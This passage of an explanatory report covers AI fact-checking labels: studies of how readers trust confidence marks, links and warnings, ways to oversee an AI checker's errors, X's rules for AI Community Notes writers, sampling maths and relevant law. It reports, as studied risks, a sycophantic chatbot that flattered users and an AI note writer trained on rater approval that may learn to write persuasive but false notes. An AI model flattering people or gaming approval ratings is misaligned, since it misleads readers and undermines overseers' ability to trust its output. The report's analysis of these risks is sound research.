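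The mark affected people's accuracy ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. Among participants who saw a mark, answers marked as high-confidence scored 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy and those marked as low-confidence scored 3.62. Correct answers also scored 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. Warren and colleagues found no sign that the mark's effect depended on whether the answer was right. Participants therefore gave misleading marks as much weight as helpful ones, as in the example where the reader's mistakes stay at 100.

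All these effects were small, and the type of label made no significant difference to trust after participants learned whether the answer was right. The incorrect answers included a starting dose of the drug that was five times too high. Participants evaluated a screenshot and had nothing at stake, so they may have read it less carefully than a patient would.

People also interpret confidence scores differently. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One user assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the interview. An operator that shows "85%" can't expect readers to use it correctly without explaining what it measures.

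*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, comes closest to testing a second model's review. Participants verified facts in AI output with help from an AI assistant. They relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, confidence and explanation, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. The participants were assigned to check facts, whereas ordinary users may have less patience for reading evidence and might skip it if no verdict is shown.

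### When links and warnings miss their target

Links can make people trust an AI answer more without helping them judge it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, to 4,927 Americans. The answers covered subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid or made-up links had the same effect as valid ones. The increase was larger among people without a college degree.

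This is consistent with the result for Theta, whose links were all real. It means bad links would increase users' trust in a product without giving them a way to find errors. Li and Aral measured trust rather than whether people reached correct conclusions, so their experiment can't show how much harm this would do.

General warnings can lower trust without changing decisions. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. A banner identifying the chatbot as an AI had no significant effect on how people saw it. Banners that warned about the flattery lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed people.

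*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on factual claims. Teaching people about the limits of AI as a source lowered their general trust in it, but specific false statements influenced their reasoning as much as before. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" may therefore do little to protect readers from a mistake they find plausible.

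### Side effects on unlabelled and true statements

When some false statements carry a warning, readers may assume that the unmarked ones are true. Pennycook and colleagues called this the *implied truth effect* in a 2020 study of news headlines, which He and colleagues cite. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking doubtful passages in AI answers, warns of the same risk, especially for methods that look for claims an AI changes from one attempt to the next. If the AI repeats a false claim every time, these methods leave it unmarked, and readers may think it has passed a check. This warning is based on how the methods work, not on a study of users.

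Some extra trust in unflagged text is reasonable. With the checker from the first section, which caught 90% of wrong claims and passed 90% of correct ones, the share of wrong claims falls from 5% overall to 0.6% among unflagged claims. But a checker that caught only a fifth of wrong claims and never flagged a correct one would reduce it to about 4%. The two products would look the same to readers, who couldn't tell how much to trust an unflagged claim.

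Missing source links can make an answer look worse. In the experiment with Theta, 29 people wrote that they had gone against its answer when it came without sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". Readers seem to learn what usually comes with an answer and notice when it is missing. A product that adds a green tick to verified sentences could therefore make readers doubt correct sentences that it hasn't checked.

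Mistaken warnings can also lower belief in true statements. Belief fell in true headlines that ChatGPT had called false, and He and colleagues cite earlier studies in which mistaken warning labels lowered trust in accurate news, known as the *tainted truth effect*. Labels can lower trust even when they are not mistaken. Li and Aral found that highlighting lowered trust in AI answers even when it included green for passages the AI was confident about, although using only orange highlights for doubtful passages lowered it more. The general disclaimer on the logic questions did not have this effect, so the harm depends on the label.

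The third concern is that readers will stop paying attention after too many false alarms. This effect is well known with other kinds of alarm, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* warns that the benefit of its disclaimer may fade for the same reason. The experiments on chatbot answers were too short to test this. Half of the participants finished the logic experiment in under ten minutes, and the typical session with Theta took about 15 minutes.

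There is some indirect evidence on how users react to a single wrong label. The users Warren and colleagues interviewed generally found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable. They were much harsher about high confidence in a wrong answer, and one said they would probably stop using AI. In the experiment, trust also fell further after a wrong answer marked as high-confidence. These reactions would favour cautious labels if users saw only a few of them. But at the 32% precision calculated earlier, about two of every three warnings would be false alarms, and no participant in these experiments used such a product for weeks.

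### Telling people that AI wrote the check

The main experiment can't show whether telling people that AI wrote a fact-check changes how they respond to it. Participants who saw the AI fact-checks knew that ChatGPT had written them, but the group that saw human fact-checks didn't know who had written theirs. The two sets also differed in accuracy and clarity. DeVerna and colleagues note that people tend to view other kinds of text, such as advertising and health messages, more negatively when they know AI wrote it. They call for a separate study of fact-checks.

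Li and Aral tested disclosure by presenting identical search answers either as AI-generated or as ordinary search results. People trusted the answers slightly less and were less willing to share them when they were presented as AI-generated. The effect on trust was the only main result that changed statistical significance in a robustness check, so it is less certain than the effects of links and highlights. The text answered a question, and readers might react differently to AI text that corrects someone else.

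An AI source could make a correction more persuasive to some readers. A 2025 study by Horne, cited in a paper by He and colleagues (including Horne), found that people with little trust in news organisations responded more to warning labels attributed to AI than to labels from other sources. The study described the AI only in general terms, not as a chatbot. The same paper cites evidence that naming AI as a source can make content seem less politically biased. On X, volunteers can see which notes are AI-written and approve them about as often as human-written notes on the same posts, but nobody has randomly hidden the AI label to measure its effect.

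Disclosure therefore probably has different effects on different readers. An average effect close to zero could result from a loss of trust among people who dislike AI and a gain among those who dislike journalists.

### Opening checks, following links and reposting

People seem to check AI answers less often than they say they do. In a survey of 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly, Warren and colleagues found that 95% claimed to verify answers at least some of the time. Looking things up online and reviewing the AI's sources were among the most common methods. But in the experiment with Theta, where four of each person's eight questions came with source links, 189 of the 308 participants (61%) never opened one. Another 45 opened at least one link every time links were provided. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the survey asked about all of a person's AI use and the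 experiment covered a few trivia questions.

Kim and colleagues found that when Theta's answer was wrong, people who opened a source link still got most questions wrong, but they did better than people who had links and ignored them (37% correct, compared with 24%). The links may not account for all of this difference, since the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

The optional checks in the headline experiment divided people in a similar way. About half of the participants opened an average of 37 of the 40 checks, and the other half opened seven or eight. Low use therefore depends partly on who the user is. A button that reveals a check may help only the people who like checking, and the others may need it more.

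In Li and Aral's experiment, people with greater trust in the AI's answers clicked more but spent less time on the answers. Links increased both clicks and time spent, while highlighting doubtful passages reduced both. If warnings make people leave sooner, those readers may avoid some false beliefs but also miss the sources that would settle the question.

The evidence about sharing on social media is stronger, though it comes from Community Notes in general, not AI-written notes specifically. In one study, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared on a post. This study measured actual reposts, whereas the headline experiment measured only what people said they would share.

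The 46% reduction applies only to reposts that would have come after the note. If 80% of a post's reposts happen before the note appears, the note prevents about 9% of the total. If half happen before it appears, it prevents 23%. On the posts that users asked Grok to check in early 2026, the typical note arrived more than seven hours after the first request. An AI writer that publishes sooner could therefore reduce reposting more, even if its notes are no more persuasive. A false note that appears early would also prevent more reposts of a true post.

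## Oversight arrangements and acceptable error rates

A label that appears sooner does more good if it is right and more harm if it is wrong. Operators therefore need a way to catch a checker's mistakes, and they have four main options. People can approve every label before users see it or recheck a random sample, a second model can review the first one's verdicts, or users can contest labels afterwards. X relies mainly on approval before display and publishes many of its rules, which makes it the best-documented example, although its rules cover notes on social media posts, not chatbot answers.

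### What each arrangement catches and costs

The checker from the first section flagged 90% of wrong claims and passed 90% of correct ones. At those rates, if 50 out of 1,000 claims were wrong, it would flag 45 of them and miss 5. It would also flag 95 of the 950 correct claims.

| Arrangement | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approve every label | False alarms, before users see them | The 5 wrong claims that the checker passed, and any false alarm the reviewers accept | 140 reviews per 1,000 claims, plus a delay |
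| People recheck a random sample | Patterns of error, including misses if the sample covers unflagged claims | Nearly all individual mistakes, which users have already seen | A few hundred reviews, however large the traffic |
| A second model reviews | Mistakes that the two models don't share | Mistakes that both models make | Computing time and a short delay |
| Users contest labels | Mistakes that someone notices and cares about | Silent rewrites, audit labels and harm done before the complaint | Little at first, but staff must also handle unfounded complaints |

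If reviewers judged each of the 140 flags for themselves and were right 90% of the time, about 41 correct flags and 10 false alarms would reach users, and precision would rise from 32% to 81%. If they approved half of the flags without checking them, 52 false alarms would reach users and precision would be 45%. Niwa and colleagues paid professional annotators $7.50 per claim, and at that rate reviewing the 140 flags would cost about $1,050.

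A second model as accurate as those reviewers would do as well if its mistakes were independent of the first model's, but they probably wouldn't be. With the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli found between graders' errors, about 43 of the 95 false alarms would remain and precision would be about 50%. Choosing a model from another company avoids bias towards closely related models, but it may not make the errors independent, because Kohli's panel already drew on seven model families.

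Contesting a label works best when someone has a stake in it. According to *Introduction*, the opening page of X's guide to Community Notes, authors who disagree with a note on their post can request additional review. Readers can also report a miss by requesting a note on a post that lacks one. A chatbot's answer has no author with a stake in its label, and the person who asked often doesn't know enough to object.

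Approval by volunteers costs more than it appears to once their time is counted. Purnell assumes that a rating takes 1.5 minutes and values volunteers' time at $15 an hour. AI writers needed 304 ratings per successful note, so on those assumptions each displayed note would take 7.6 hours of volunteers' time, worth $114. That is about fifteen times what the Japanese study paid for a professional verdict on one claim. The comparison is rough, because the 304 includes ratings of notes that failed, and the vote also tests whether people who usually disagree will accept the note. X doesn't pay for the volunteers' time, so it has less reason to economise on it than an operator with salaried reviewers.

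Requiring approval before display also leaves many falsehoods unmarked, including the vast majority of the false US midterm claims in the NewsGuard study that AFP reported on.

### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

Nobody seems to have measured how often people who approve AI-written notes or corrections catch the errors in them. The experiments described earlier suggest that people tend to defer to the AI. Readers in the study by He and colleagues didn't discount false alarms, and participants in the study by Jain and colleagues relied too much on an AI assistant that showed its verdict. Trained reviewers might do better than either group, but they have more labels to get through.

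Reporting on X is more encouraging, though anecdotal. In November 2025 CJR described many AI drafts that were inaccurate or lacked crucial context. One draft placed an incident on 9 September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", and another called the sitting president a private citizen. Raters kept both from appearing. Most Americans could spot these mistakes without looking anything up, so the examples don't show whether raters would notice a wrong casualty figure or a misdated photograph.

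Bad notes may also stay hidden because no one rates them. CJR found that well over three-quarters of the notes written since September 2025, by people and AI alike, were still unrated. These notes stay hidden whether they are true or false. Hidden notes can still do harm, as the "No Kings" draft did, because contributors can see them and share screenshots.

An operator can measure reviewers' deference to the checker by mixing known mistakes into their queue. If reviewers approve 30 of 100 planted false alarms, roughly 30% of similar real ones are probably getting through. The operator can also hide the checker's verdict until the reviewer has read the evidence and made a decision. Both steps take time, and the estimate is reliable only if the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones.

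### X's tests for AI note writers

X screens a new AI writer's notes with automatic checks instead of manual review. Miller and colleagues describe three checks on the account's latest 50 notes, which volunteers don't rate at this stage. Accounts that pass can publish notes for volunteers to rate, and are then subject to limits that depend on those ratings.

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Entry: links | At least 95% of the 50 notes have links that open |
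| Entry: abuse | An automatic classifier clears at least 98% of harassment or abuse |
| Entry: quality score | At least 30% score above the bottom fifth of successful notes, and no more than 30% score below the bottom twentieth |
| 50 notes a day | Hit rate of 10% |
| 500 notes a day, the maximum | Hit rate of 20% |
| Any feed beyond the smallest | At least 100 notes written, a hit rate of at least 5%, and no more than 10% of notes rated not helpful |
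| The largest feed | Also, at least 100 more notes rated helpful than not helpful in the past 90 days |

The ClaimOpinion model produces the quality score, and the threshold is lenient. An applicant can meet it even if 15 of their 50 notes score worse than 95% of the notes that have succeeded on X.

Fifty notes is also a small sample. A writer with one broken link in every ten notes has about an 11% chance of passing the link check on any given set of 50. Because the check uses the latest 50, the writer can keep submitting notes until a set passes.

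By the time of the study, 65 accounts had started the process and 13 had given up before submitting 50 notes. Of the other 52, five failed on the quality score and 47 passed. Miller and colleagues list no account that failed on links or abuse. Fifteen of the 47 never published a note, and 19 were still active. The entry tests therefore screen out very few of the developers who complete them, and most of the control comes later, from the hit rate:

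hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) ÷ (notes rated helpful + notes rated not helpful + notes still waiting)

X calculates the hit rate over a recent period. The 14-day version ignores waiting notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for choosing posts that few people see. If 100 of a writer's notes count, and raters find 22 helpful and 2 not helpful while 76 are waiting, the hit rate is 20% and the writer can submit 500 notes a day. Human writers, on average, would not qualify for that limit. Of their notes with enough ratings, 10.4% reach "rated helpful" and 9.0% are rejected, a hit rate of about 1.4%.

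None of these thresholds tests whether a note is true. The link check confirms only that a page opens, not that it supports the note, and ClaimOpinion assesses the text without looking anything up. A note on the photo of the flooded airport could name the wrong earlier storm and still pass all the entry checks, if it used neutral language and had a working link to a weather service. If raters then approved it, the hit rate would go up. In the example with 22 helpful notes, the writer would still have the maximum quota if five of them were false, as long as nobody noticed.

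The hit rate also penalises some accurate notes. A well-sourced note on a partisan claim can collect dozens of ratings and still be pending because the two sides disagree, and this counts against its writer. This happened to the failed notes on the Los Angeles vote count. A developer who wants a larger quota therefore has a reason to avoid such claims, even though correcting them may matter more than correcting a misattributed film clip.

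X's hit rate has one advantage over Purnell's verdict success rate, which ignores notes that never get a verdict. The hit rate still counts notes that the writer deletes as submissions, so a writer can't improve its record by withdrawing weak notes.

### Who should write and who should decide

On X, AI may write Community Notes, but only people may rate them. Li, De and colleagues (2025) defend this arrangement in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, arguing that people trust the notes because of who evaluates them, not who drafts them. AI can supply speed and volume, while human writers cover breaking news, niche subjects and posts whose meaning depends on how people will read them. Three of the authors worked on Community Notes at X, so the paper is partly a company's case for its own design.

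However, it also describes several risks. An AI that learns to maximise helpfulness ratings may write persuasive but false notes and become good at assembling evidence for almost any claim. Human writers may lose interest if AI writes notes before they do. Notes may converge on one bland, inoffensive style, and raters may have more notes than they can handle.

X has since experienced at least part of this. It trained one of its writing models on raters' approval, which is the condition for the first risk. More than half of the notes without a verdict in June 2026 had too few ratings to succeed. Evidence on whether people are writing less is mixed, as the earlier comparison of AI and human notes showed.

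To help raters, Li and colleagues suggest a debate between two AI systems. One would attack a note by checking its sources and looking for counter-evidence, the other would defend it, and the rater would judge the arguments. This would give raters evidence rather than just a verdict, and Jain and colleagues found that this kind of help worked better. But if both systems find the same incorrect page, neither will raise the problem. To reduce the number of ratings needed, Li and colleagues also propose reusing approved notes on similar posts. Raters would then need a way to reject the match as well as the note, since an accurate note can be irrelevant to a new post.

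For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Basak Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers. Many said that AI should assist but should not publish notes without human oversight. Most already used AI for jobs such as transcription and finding earlier fact-checks. Their worries about it included invented sources and poor knowledge of local politics and language.

The study turns their views into a system with separate tracks. Users flag posts, and AI sorts them by how complex and risky their claims are. Volunteers, with AI help, handle simple cases such as an old image presented as new or a misattributed quote. Professionals investigate claims that are hotly contested, need expertise or could cause harm, and volunteers can pass difficult cases to them.

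Such a system would use scarce experts where mistakes would do the most harm, which X's rules don't provide for. Its weak point is the AI's sorting of posts. If the AI treats a dangerous health claim as a simple case, no expert may see it, so the operator would have to recheck a sample of the posts sent to volunteers. The interviews took place between May and September 2025, and X admitted its first AI writer on 2 September, so the fact-checkers can have had little or no experience with AI notes. They also have an interest in the outcome, since the study recommends that platforms help fund their work.

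Purnell would instead let AI rate notes as well, so that people see promising ones sooner. X would label the AI ratings and review them regularly. This might save volunteers time. In seven months, they marked AI notes as "not needed" 277,282 times, which Purnell estimates took 6,900 hours. But letting AI rate notes would abandon the main principle of Li and colleagues' proposal.

Purnell also recommends a minimum success rate for AI writers, with automatic suspension for accounts that stay below it. Two of the 24 active accounts did worse than the average human writer, with verdict success rates of 31.6% and 46.2%. They had written only 101 and 217 notes, most of which probably never got a verdict. A suspension rule would therefore need a minimum number of verdicts, or it would suspend some writers because of bad luck.

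In some countries, raters may make community notes unreliable. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, warns that the notes depend on a diverse and independent group of contributors who rate in good faith. Coordinated groups can get misleading notes approved. The board advises Meta not to introduce notes in countries with a history of coordinated disinformation networks. It also says Meta should not introduce them before or during major elections where the risk to political institutions is significant and Meta's safeguards are insufficient.

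### X's own writer under X's rules

X sets the entry tests and quotas, runs the scoring formula and, through six accounts, writes most of the AI notes. DiResta and colleagues express the concern in the title of their briefing, which says that X handed fact-checking to the crowd and "Then it became the crowd." A copy of X's guide says that X "doesn't write, rate or moderate notes" unless they break its rules, but the claim about writing is no longer accurate.

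Miller and colleagues answer that X's AI writer follows the same rules as everyone else's. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on the site shows that people value them. That number also depends on how many notes X's software submits, so it is weak evidence of quality.

Bias in which posts get notes is a greater danger than partisan wording, and harder to police, because raters from both sides have to approve a note but can't vote on one that nobody wrote. Purnell warned in June 2026 that a few large operators could tilt the system, or leave a gap if they stopped. Nothing published shows that X's AI writer avoids particular people or subjects. Outsiders could test this because X publishes the writer's code, prompts and notes, but they would have to compare similar posts by different authors.

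Outside reviews of accuracy would also help. According to X's guide, professional reviewers in the pilot gave most notes high marks for accuracy, and it was "rare to find a note that reviewers agree is inaccurate". The page gives no error rate or sample size, and that wording would not count a note as inaccurate if the reviewers disagreed about it. The pilot also ended years before AI began writing notes.

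The 2024 study of vaccine notes is a better model. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, reviewers including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist judged a random sample of 205 notes. They found about 97% of the notes accurate, so the accuracy rate for all such notes was probably between 94% and 99%. X could commission the same kind of review for AI-written notes on elections or wars.

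### Sizing a human recheck

The number of labels an operator needs depends on how common the mistake is and how precise the estimate has to be:

labels needed = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

Measuring a false-alarm rate near 10% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 labels (1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03²). At $7.50 each, they would cost $2,880.

Those 384 claims must all be correct, because the rate is the share of correct claims that the checker flags. If 5% of claims are wrong, the operator needs a random sample of about 404 claims to get 384 correct ones. To measure precision, the operator samples flags instead, and needs about 930 of them for the same margin if precision is 32%.

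When reviewers find no mistakes at all, a shortcut gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of labels

Finding no errors in 300 labels means that the true error rate is probably below 1%. One error raises that limit to 1.6%, and five raise it to 3.5%.

Operators also have to sample unflagged content to find the errors the checker missed. Suppose a checker that flags 90% of wrong claims and passes 90% of correct ones handles 100,000 claims a day, of which 5,000 are wrong. It flags 14,000 claims, including 4,500 of the wrong ones. Reviewers who look only at flagged claims can measure the checker's precision, but they won't find the 500 wrong claims among the other 86,000.

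Missed errors are hard to find by sampling because only 0.6% of the unflagged claims are wrong. A sample of 300 would contain no wrong claims about one time in six. The operator could then conclude that fewer than 1% of unflagged claims were wrong, but 1% of the 86,000 unflagged claims is 860 misses, which would mean the checker catches as few as 84% of wrong claims.

These numbers assume independent claims chosen at random. Claims from the same answer are often wrong together, for instance when the chatbot has misread a document. If an operator takes ten claims from each answer, and mistakes within an answer have a correlation of 0.1, it needs 1.9 times as many labels, or about 730 instead of 384. Taking one or two claims from each of many answers is better.

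A random sample also gives little information about rare subjects. If 1% of claims concern drug doses, a sample of 384 claims will contain about four such claims. An operator that worries about doses should sample those claims separately, and do so again whenever it changes the checker or the model that writes the answers.

### How much error is acceptable

X's rules, the fact-checkers' proposals and Purnell's recommendations contain no maximum acceptable rate of false alarms or misses for AI-written labels. X's 95% and 98% thresholds concern links and abuse. A single accuracy threshold would make little sense, because the harm from a false alarm or a miss varies so much from claim to claim.

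An operator can work out its own limit by comparing those harms. Flagging a claim does harm if the claim is correct, and not flagging it does harm if it is wrong. A flag is therefore worth showing when:

probability that the claim is wrong > harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

A checker might review a chatbot's answer about the most paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. If it passes an answer that is too high, the user could suffer liver damage, whereas if it flags a correct answer, the user may have to read the packet or call a pharmacist. If the missed error is 50 times as harmful as the false alarm, a warning is worth showing whenever the claim has more than about a 2% chance of being wrong. The example checker's 32% precision is well above that threshold.

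A wrong release year for a film does almost no harm, while a false alarm wastes the user's time and may lead them to ignore later warnings. If a false alarm is twice as harmful as a missed error, the operator should show a warning only when the claim is at least 67% likely to be wrong. Most of the example checker's flags would fall below this threshold, so the operator would do better to record them as audit labels.

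Across the 1,000 claims, the example checker catches 45 errors and raises 95 false alarms. If readers act on every flag, the checker does more good than harm only if a miss is at least 2.1 times as harmful as a false alarm.

The ratios in these examples are invented, and subject matter alone doesn't determine what they should be. A false alarm on correct advice to keep taking a blood thinner could lead a patient to stop, which might be as dangerous as a missed error. The form of the correction or label also matters, since silently rewriting that advice would do more damage than a warning that leads the patient to consult a doctor.

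Full Fact (2025) told Meta's Oversight Board that X's Community Notes used to ask volunteers whether many people would believe a post and whether it could do considerable harm. The answers could have helped to weight notes by the seriousness of the post, but X removed the questions in 2024. Its hit rate now counts a note on a dangerous cure the same as a note on a celebrity rumour.

### What the law requires

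The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary fact-checking of posts or chatbot answers, so the oversight requirement does not apply to most checkers. Even high-risk systems need only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which their makers must declare.

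The Act's transparency duties, due to start in August 2026, are more relevant. Chatbots must make clear that users are dealing with an AI. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. X labels AI-written notes on the rating form and on each note's detail page. It is doubtful whether X could rely on the exception instead. Volunteers review the notes, but X tells users that notes don't represent its views, so it is unclear who would take editorial responsibility for them.

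The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to regulating error rates. Platforms above a certain size must report on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error, but the law sets no maximum rate. Users who complain that a platform has removed or demoted their post are also entitled to a decision that isn't purely automated. A context note that leaves a lawful post in place may fall outside both rules, since the law defines moderation mainly as action against content that is illegal or breaks a platform's terms.

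The United States has no equivalent, and Purnell argues that it should not adopt one. American platforms rely on Section 230, a law that protects them from liability for what their users post and for moderating in good faith. Purnell credits the law with making Community Notes possible, because without it X could face a lawsuit over every mistaken note. However, the protection covers content that somebody else provides, so it is less clear that it would apply if X's own software wrote a false and damaging note.
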